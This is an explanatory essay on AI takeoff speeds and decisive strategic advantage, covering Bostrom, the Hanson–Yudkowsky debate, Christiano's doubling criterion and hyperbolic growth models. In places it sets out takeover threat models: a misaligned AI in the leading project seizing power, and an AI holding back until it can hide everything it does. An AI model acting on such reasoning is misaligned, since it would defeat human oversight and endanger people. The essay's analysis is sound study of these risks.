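# Soft takeoff and decisive strategic advantage: can gradual AI progress still leave one project dominant?

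## The idea of a single dominant AI project before 2018

A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which one company, government or artificial intelligence (AI) system could overpower all the others. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether anyone could reach that position if AI improves gradually and many groups are building it. During the 2010s, many of them came to think that only a sudden leap could put one group too far ahead for the others to catch up. Their concepts come mostly from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the argument goes back to a 2008 dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

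### Basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people in common sense and in the ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of subjects. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in these abilities. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a takeoff using two levels of ability. The lower level, the human baseline, is the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools of a developed country. The higher level is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity as of about 2014. A takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches strong superintelligence, Bostrom's term for ability vastly above the higher level.

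Recursive self-improvement might drive a takeoff. An AI works on its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky begins his account of the idea with a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's.

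Bostrom defines a project as having a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are large enough to let it achieve complete world domination. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, still starts from this definition. It considers a route without fighting, in which one country's economy outgrows all the others.

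A project with a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. He thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or could have acquired one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The United States instead proposed, in the Baruch plan of 1946, to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, and Stalin refused. It is hard to know whether the advantage was decisive. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941–42, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

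Bostrom lists several things that can keep a human organisation from seizing power. People rarely stake everything on a gamble, they accept moral limits on what they do, and they cannot foresee how the attempt would turn out. Conspirators also have to fear that a smaller clique will push them out next. He doubts that these restraints would bind a superintelligent AI acting as a single agent. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, also distinguished being able to seize power from doing so. He worried that an AI with bad goals inside the leading project might take over, but thought that people who controlled a well-behaved one might hold back, and perhaps help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

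### Bostrom on speed and lags

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. These boundaries are approximate. In the next chapter, he counts takeoffs lasting up to weeks as fast and those lasting "many years" or more as slow.

He works out how many projects will win by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between the first project and the second. If the gap is longer than the takeoff, the leader finishes its takeoff before the follower starts. If the takeoff is much longer than the gap, several projects go through it at the same time, and none is ever far enough ahead to dominate.

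For the size of the gap he turned to six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
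| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically significant projects. His evidence is thin, because all six cases come from one rivalry, and three of the gaps are four months or less while the other three are three years or more. Espionage and published information helped the second project in many of the races, so the figures describe leads that rivals were working to close.

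Software would be a closer comparison, but Bostrom found it less informative because competing programs are released in stages and seldom do quite the same job. His best example is from cryptography. Academic researchers published two of the central ideas of public-key encryption in 1976 and 1978, and it emerged much later that cryptographers in a British government agency had known both since the early 1970s. Gaps have shrunk over the long run; China once kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. Bostrom allows that surveillance and globalisation may shorten them further, but not eliminate them, because a rival that has bet on the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can see exactly what the leader is doing.

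Every gap in the table is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He therefore thought that one project would very probably go through a fast takeoff alone, and that several would very probably go through a slow one at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, where both the lag and the takeoff last months or years, he thought either outcome could easily happen. He also thought a slow takeoff was less likely, but admitted that nobody could rule it out.

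Copying the leader helps followers, but Bostrom denies that it helps them more the further they fall behind. He compares a follower to a racing cyclist, who is sheltered by the riders just ahead but loses that shelter if they get too far away. A project with a long lead may be working on systems so different from its rivals' that its discoveries are useless to them. It may also be able to prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals, and if the leader is itself an AI, it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe.

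Two projects can also go through overlapping takeoffs and still differ greatly in capability. Bostrom gives an example in which a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. If the second project starts six months after the first, the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover and begins its fastest growth. Bostrom thinks this would be enough for the leader to disable its competitors for good.

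The last stretch is so short because of the way he models improvement. The rate at which a system gains intelligence equals the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how strongly it resists improvement (he calls the second quantity recalcitrance). In one illustration, people supply a constant effort *c*, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's capability *I*, and the system doubles in capability every 18 months. Near the crossover the system's own effort, which Bostrom sets equal to *I*, joins in:

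d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

At the crossover, *I* equals *c*, so the total effort has doubled. Capability then doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its crossover level in just under 18 months. A rival following the same curve six months behind would by then have reached less than four times that crossover level.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI does all the work itself, growth is ordinary exponential growth, and the ratio between two projects on the same curve never changes. Bostrom offers both cases only as illustrations and says the true shape of the recalcitrance curve is not well known.

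### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

The earlier dispute was about where improvement comes from. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts in which they argued it, along with a live rematch from 2011. "Foom" is their word for the sudden ascent of a self-improving AI. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes Hanson as saying that he disputed how fast one AI system would grow relative to all the others, not whether an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's.

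Yudkowsky argued that the processes producing improvements had themselves barely changed so far. Natural selection produced ever more complicated animals without changing much as a process, and modern scientists work with the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code could improve the process of improvement too. He also expected the gains to stay in one place, because AIs of different designs store what they learn in different forms and so cannot easily trade it, and a change to one program's code is of little use to a program built differently. The AI projects of 2008 borrowed some published algorithms and did the rest of the work themselves. A system that learned to improve itself would therefore keep its improvements and the further gains they made possible.

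Hanson asked why anyone who would not believe this of a company should believe it of an AI. He imagined a firm called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main results to itself, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out to build tools for building better tools and demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected AI developers to settle on common standards, as developers of other technologies have, and to leave behind anyone who worked alone.

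Hanson also argued from history that the growth rate of the human economy had jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the first movers took a smaller share each time. The first humans displaced their rivals almost entirely. Farming spread about equally through farmers expanding into new land and locals copying them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but its regions needed one another as trading partners, and others could imitate them. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed that leaks affect how far a winner pulls ahead, but gave more weight to how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability.

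In one short exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed a slower takeoff. Hanson had understood Yudkowsky to be proposing growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said that this was not his view, and that his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of." So even then, a longer takeoff did not settle the matter, because much depended on how long a leader could keep its work secret.

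Neither man's expectations about the technology have held up well. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, and Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. The leading systems of the 2020s are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Hanson also expected software copies of human brains to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. This is one reason why *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a history of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side.

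### From gradual progress to no dominant project

Commenting on Bostrom's chapter in the 2014 reading group, Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became ten thousand times more productive. At a thousand times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI's abilities improved very quickly, above all if nobody saw it coming, but otherwise saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. He also thought it possible, though fairly unlikely, that the capacity to do AI research would suddenly become most of what matters in the world, in which case a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent.

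Others turned this into a general rule. Astral Codex Ten gives the common version, that in a fast takeoff whoever has the first transformative AI controls what follows, while in a slow one the outcome depends on the usual competition among governments and firms. Kokotajlo, who set out to refute the rule in 2019, paraphrased the argument he kept hearing for it. According to that argument, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and a single project is very unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop as industry did, with continuous growth across many rival groups that trade with and steal from one another. Some competitor will always be just behind the leader, and coalitions will form to close the gap.

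Bostrom's book only partly supports this. His argument for several winners was about takeoffs that last decades, and his one-year example ends with a single winner even though two projects are in takeoff at once. In 2018, Christiano defined a gradual takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Such a takeoff could be over in a few years, and Bostrom would probably have called it moderate.

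## Christiano's 2018 definition of slow takeoff and the case for it

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) cared less about how long a takeoff lasts than about what the world looks like just before the most powerful AI arrives. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a shorter post from the same year, he described the opposing picture as a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to get a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* section by section in an online chat in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano live. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript.

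### The doubling criterion

Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling of world output is complete before the first one-year doubling begins. He expected the same order for other pairs of intervals, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes growth of 100 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or less than 3 per cent growth a year. In a slow takeoff, the economy therefore has to spend some time growing far faster than it does today before growth reaches 100 per cent. Christiano thought, for example, that growth of about 50 per cent a year would probably come years before growth of 100 per cent,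 rather than months or decades before. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent.

The four-year doubling must end before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, every one-year doubling would also complete a four-year doubling, and even the most abrupt takeoff would count as slow. For example, if world output stayed at 100 for three years and jumped to 200 in the fourth, it would have doubled within four years, but nobody would have had any warning. One earlier year of 50 per cent growth is not enough to make a takeoff slow. Three years of 3 per cent growth followed by a year of 50 per cent growth raise output by only 64 per cent, so the economy would need a second year of roughly 50 per cent growth before the first one-year doubling began.

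Bostrom's categories depend on how long an AI takes to get from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. Christiano's criterion does not refer to AI, so the two definitions can disagree in either direction. If an AI made that transition in a week, after weaker systems had already doubled the economy over four years, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. If AI instead improved for ten years inside laboratories, with little effect on output, and then transformed the economy all at once, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition but not by Bostrom's.

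By this test, a fast takeoff would have a precedent, but not one from the last five thousand years. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, applied the general form of the criterion to estimates of past world output and found two apparent exceptions to the pattern of slower doublings coming first. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years before that, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the figures for such early periods are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception, because slower doublings came before the faster ones.

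A commenter on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, restated the criterion in terms of revenue. The commenter guessed that AI was then earning billions of dollars a year. In the commenter's view, a slow takeoff would be very likely if revenue rose to tens of trillions. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome would depend heavily on the value speculative investors placed on AGI.

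### Larger effects, sooner

The word "slow" is misleading. For a given arrival date of the most powerful AI, a slow takeoff means that AI changes the world more before then, because the weaker systems matter more. Christiano also thought an intelligence explosion very likely. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him describing AI as "just another, faster step" in growth that was already accelerating. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

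Yudkowsky thought it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff brings effects sooner. He argued that the date of superintelligence depends on how AI works, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to arrive later, counting from today. Both men can be right, since Christiano was counting back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021. Christiano's way of counting is more useful for the question of dominance, because it concerns how strong everyone else will be when the leader reaches superintelligence.

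They did disagree about the criterion itself. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone and began using the planet for its own purposes. If that counted as the first one-year doubling, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would precede it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that visible change would make people act. Christiano had written that by the time extremely powerful AI emerged, probably everyone would already be "freaking out". Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators kept to their usual pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own supply. Similarly, a slow takeoff would give rivals more warning about a leading AI project, but they might still not form a coalition against it.

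### The argument from slightly worse systems

Christiano's main argument starts from the premise that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. So before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly less intelligent one. He then argues that the slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability. If so, the world will already have changed radically by the time the better system exists.

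He made the same case in terms of money. If a project can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could almost certainly have justified raising half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would merely transform the world, because it would have earned them enormous profits before the better system appeared. They could also have used the weaker AI to gain a large military advantage and then taken what the slower project had.

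Christiano thought the historical record strongly supported this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A bomb with slightly too little fissile material does not produce a slightly smaller explosion. He said he would be pretty persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for expecting a jump with nuclear weapons, but he had not found any that were.

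Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system comes first but disputed that it would have nearly the same effect. He argued that a precursor can have 95 per cent of the technology and much less than 10 per cent of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 per cent of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

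He also thought that the world contains thresholds of its own, even if the technology does not. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to wait, while one that can hide everything can act. And laws and bureaucracies may keep useful systems out of most of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and distribution take up nearly all the time. (Whether output is a good measure of AI's effects became a dispute of its own.)

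These examples show that the second step of Christiano's argument can fail. They are weaker evidence that it usually fails, because Yudkowsky picked famous successes, and he granted that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their most important product. Amazon is also a poor counterexample, because Christiano's claim was about how useful a technology is at each stage, whoever makes it. Online shopping could become useful gradually even if nearly all the profits went to one seller. Amazon is more relevant to dominance, because it shows that one company can far outgrow rivals that share most of its ideas, without any leap in the technology.

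Coding assistants were a closer test. When Yudkowsky and Christiano spoke in 2021, OpenAI had recently released a coding model called Codex. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a radically better demo than anything before it but still not useful. He predicted a series of poor assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would greatly speed up programming before AI transformed the world. Coding tools then improved in steps, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. This supports Christiano's view of how the technology improves, but it doesn't show that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one year.

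### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their lineages separated only a few million years ago and their brains have much in common, but only humans build power stations. If the last AI system before AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be of little use, and its successor could transform the world.

He answered that evolution had not selected animals for usefulness. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on science, technology, or building up knowledge across generations. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals and without foresight, so it may pass over a change that would eventually let a whole group dominate its surroundings. It would therefore not be surprising if a fairly simple change made chimpanzees much better at science, technology, and building up knowledge. AI developers will select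 for usefulness all along, so Christiano expected it to improve smoothly.

Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because Christiano had shown that the case of evolution was different and then assumed that the difference would make progress smooth. Yudkowsky thought the important fact was that such a jump was possible at all. Natural selection adds only a limited number of genes at a time, yet the brains it produced for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans could also handle nuclear engineering. He inferred that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must add a huge range of abilities at once. AI developers might come across a similar change before their less general systems have doubled the economy.

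The AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's answer into two questions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? Will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems? He put the probability of a yes at 50 per cent for the first question and 30 per cent for the second, but stressed that both numbers were very rough.

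On the first question, Ngo asked why no other species has anything close to human culture. He gave 45 per cent to the explanation that suits Christiano best, that evolution does not directly select for cultural skills in animals with weaker mental and social abilities. Language, for example, needs a speaker and a listener who can trust the speaker. He gave 15 per cent to the idea that cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire, and 40 per cent to the possibility that culture is not very useful until an animal's other abilities are good enough. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest how this last possibility could produce a jump. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, a chain of learners lasts about 10 links on average. At 95 per cent it lasts about 20. A small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives, which gives people more time to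 improve it.

Ngo has reasons for his doubts about the second question that do not depend on chimpanzees. A whole field can pursue the wrong ideas for years, as AI researchers did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so an idea that would have brought a modest gain when it was first possible may bring a much larger one when someone tries it. Developers also understand little of what happens inside the networks they train, and may train them on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. They would then be selecting for something other than usefulness, much as evolution did.

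Rohin Shah, commenting on Ngo's post, objected that Christiano's argument was about what the process selects for, not how clever the process is. Shah gave the example of someone who studies physics for years and then picks up abstract algebra very quickly. A graph of their ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because they had been working on physics until then. For the comparison with evolution to hold, Shah argued, Ngo would have to show that people are not selecting AI systems for intelligence. Ngo replied that culture does eventually help animals reproduce, so one could equally say that evolution had been selecting for the right thing but doing it badly.

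In the same discussion, another commenter combined Ngo's two numbers and got an 85 per cent chance that Christiano's answer fails. This is the chance that the answer to at least one of the questions is no, if the questions are independent. Others objected that answering yes to the first question might favour a fast takeoff instead, because if a simple change could transform a chimpanzee, a simple change might also transform an AI. Ngo moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

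Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, went further than Christiano and rejected the comparison with evolution altogether. The animals in one generation together take billions of learning steps, and nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Evolution carries forward only a slight change in which traits are common. Once humans could pass on much more of what they had learned, their abilities could grow rapidly without much further change to their brains. Developers do not throw away nearly everything an AI has learned, so they have no similar loss to fix.

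Pope's argument greatly weakens the chimpanzee comparison, but it cannot show that AI progress will have no jumps. A single evolutionary event that both sides can explain cannot settle how AI will develop. Ngo's point about neglected ideas seems the more serious problem for Christiano, because it applies even if developers are selecting for exactly the right thing.

### Missing insights

Christiano doubted that AGI depends on finding a "secret sauce", meaning one or two ideas without which systems will be much less useful. He thought that technologies had rarely developed this way, and that AI had depended less on key insights than most. He asked his opponents for their best historical counterexamples.

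Yudkowsky's examples of jumps were fission weapons, the Wright brothers and several AI systems, including two from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surprised researchers who already knew its predecessor. He attributed AlphaFold 2's success to DeepMind's rare ability to combine many ideas in a single system, which is a reason to expect a jump in progress and also a lead for one project.

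Christiano attributed AlphaGo's rapid progress to a jump in spending. People had spent little on computer Go until DeepMind put a large team on it, and rapid progress is easier on a neglected problem. He did not expect AGI to be neglected. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach something like trillions before takeoff. A newcomer would then have to beat an industry that had already invested enormous sums. He admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened with board games, so neither man could show whether AlphaGo had improved faster than one would expect from its budget.

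Christiano gave a similar answer to the suggestion that AI might suddenly become general enough to learn anything. If generality is so valuable, he argued, designers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but objected that it fell far short of what Christiano needed to show. He argued that a four-year doubling of the economy could come first only if developers had a system general enough to cause it but unable to improve itself into something far stronger, and if nobody could build anything better during those four years. He asked why building something better would take so long once someone gave the first weak general system a hundred times more computing power.

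That is a good objection to treating a four-year doubling as the default. Heavy spending makes it less likely that one group will find a cheap improvement everyone else has missed, but it does not guarantee that the economy has time to absorb each improvement before the next.

### Self-improvement

Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. He said in 2021 that AI would at some point double the overall speed of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and that it would then take around a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

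Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if *k* = 0.999 and grows by about the same factor if *k* = 1.001. A tiny change in *k* determines whether the reaction dies out or grows without limit. An AI that is mediocre at self-improvement could therefore come five days before a great one instead of five years.

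The comparison shows that a smooth change can have an abrupt result, but it doesn't show how abrupt. At *k* = 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles in 693 generations, which is quick because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI research took a month, doubling at the same *k* would take nearly 58 years. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how far *k* has risen above 1 and how long a generation lasts, not just on whether *k* has passed 1.

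Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, and not when doubling took a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the rate of AI progress well enough to say when AI was as fast as human researchers. He said humans had taken about 10,000 years, almost no time on the scale of evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI. He thought the equivalent for AI might be a month, or possibly an hour. This estimate relies on the same comparison with evolution that Christiano and Pope rejected.

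Christiano allowed that self-improvement could take off suddenly in one case, where people at first refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities. If they later changed their minds, all the delayed progress could arrive at once, and he thought a hard takeoff would then be very likely. If human gatekeepers held research back so much that AI never doubled the speed of research, his prediction would be wrong.

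### What a 12-month lead would take

In Christiano's slow-takeoff scenario, AGI arrives in a world where everything already happens very quickly and everyone is already very powerful. He wrote that a project 12 months ahead in such a world might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he thought that getting 12 months ahead would be about as hard as building aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else.

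The advantage a lead gives depends on how much progress the world makes in that time. If the world is innovating 30 times as fast, a one-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace, and a project that wants one has to make 30 years' worth of discoveries that nobody else has made. The advantage depends just as much on how strong the rivals are. Christiano thought that even an AI well short of AGI would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage if someone had introduced it into the world of 2018. In a slow takeoff, others would have systems nearly as good by the time that AI existed.

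His comparison with aeroplanes assumes that a project has to build its lead after the world has sped up. But a project might enter the takeoff already a year ahead. If its rivals still needed a year to catch up while everyone's progress accelerated, that one-year lead would represent more and more progress. Kokotajlo's 2019 reply started from that possibility.

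## Why slow takeoff still means hyperbolic growth

Christiano expected growth to keep accelerating once the world economy was doubling every four years. He had explained why in *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), an essay about the economy's past doubling times. The first doubling after AD 1 took about 1,000 years, the one ending in 1765 took 200, the one ending in 1900 took 40, and the one ending in 1975 took 15. Doublings have taken 20 years or more since then, but he expected the acceleration to resume, with doublings of roughly 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. In his illustration, the 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and the half-year one in June 2043, though he had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

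This is a slow takeoff by his 2018 definition, because output doubles between 2040 and 2042, before the first one-year doubling begins. But the five-year doubling ends only three years before the one-year doubling does. Growth is hyperbolic when its rate rises as output grows, as it does here, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

### The growth equation

One equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. If *Y* is world output and ^ means "to the power of", then

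growth rate of *Y* = *a* × *Y*^*B*

The constant *a* sets the overall pace, and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* = 0, the growth rate is always *a*, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If *B* is greater than 0, a larger economy grows faster, and output after *t* years is

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*)^(1/*B*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start. As *t* approaches *T*, the denominator shrinks to zero and output goes to infinity. *T* equals 1 divided by the product of *B* and the starting growth rate, so the faster an economy is already growing, the less time the curve has left.

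Each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the previous one. With *B* = 1 that is half as long, so a four-year doubling is followed by doublings of two years, one year, six months, and so on. These later doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, so the curve diverges four years after the first doubling ends.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a version of the equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated *B* at about 0.55, which means each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the last.

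| | *B* = 0 | *B* = 0.55 | *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling (years) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 4 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| From the end of the first doubling to infinity | never | 8.6 | 4 |

With the lower value of *B*, growth is still hyperbolic but accelerates more slowly. In Christiano's terms, about five and a half years pass between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling, compared with two years if *B* = 1. Any value up to 2 gives a slow takeoff. Above 2, each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, so the first one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling has finished.

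Christiano's definition does not require hyperbolic growth. An economy could meet it by going from four-year doublings to one-year doublings and then continuing to double every year. But he expected the acceleration to continue, because he thought its past causes would start working again.

### People, machines and ideas

More output can support more people or machines. If they produce more ideas, those ideas raise output again. Ideas are special in this loop because any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a field or a drill.

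Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each factor in the next generation. Each factor grows from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. A third round would multiply output by 49. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each generation.

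Economists usually avoided this result. Robert Solow's 1950s growth model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate whatever happens to the economy, which produces steady growth. Roodman found that when output feeds back into technology as it does into everything else, the model economy either explodes or decays towards zero. Under broadly plausible assumptions, it usually explodes. This can happen even if ideas become harder to find, because the resources for finding them also grow.

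For most of history the loop ran through population. Better farming fed more people without making most of them much richer. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population, but that creatures able to communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

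*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This corresponds to a *B* of about 1.01, and the estimates differed from the curve by only about 7 per cent on average. It also implied an infinite population late in 2026, which they dated to Friday 13 November.

That day has now passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. The formula gives about 96 billion for the start of 2025. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says the formula also implied that population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is shorter than a pregnancy. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of five and a half years either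 way. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

People did have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, had halved by 2020. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's totals stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, which was about 25 years after the growth rate peaked. A good fit to the level of population, or of output, can hide a change in the process behind it.

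Economic acceleration stopped at about the same time, during the 1960s and early 1970s. Extra output was now making people richer instead of more numerous. Industrial machines could replace muscle but could not come up with new ideas, so building more of them did not add researchers. Countries could still move a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise forever.

AI could restore the missing link by turning money into researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a standard equation for the growth of technology *A*, developed by the economist Charles Jones:

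d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *L* is research labour and *δ* is a constant. *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, who may duplicate one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate *n*, technology eventually grows at a steady rate of *λn*/*β*. If their number stops growing, progress gradually slows towards zero.

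Now suppose that AI does the research, and that *A* measures how efficiently it uses computing power. Research labour is then the available computing power *C* multiplied by *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

The growth rate of *A* is now proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so *λ* − *β* has the same role as *B*. If *λ* is larger than *β*, efficiency grows hyperbolically even without more chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the equation describes AI software, and world output would follow the same path only if better software quickly made the rest of the economy more productive.

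A broader version of the argument does not depend on software improving itself. Machines that can do all human work, including building more machines, could make the economy grow exponentially without any new ideas. If the larger economy also produced better technology, growth would become hyperbolic. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* considers whether AI could have this effect by letting capital replace labour. It defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, which is enough to double output in about 2.6 years.

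### Is the historical curve real?

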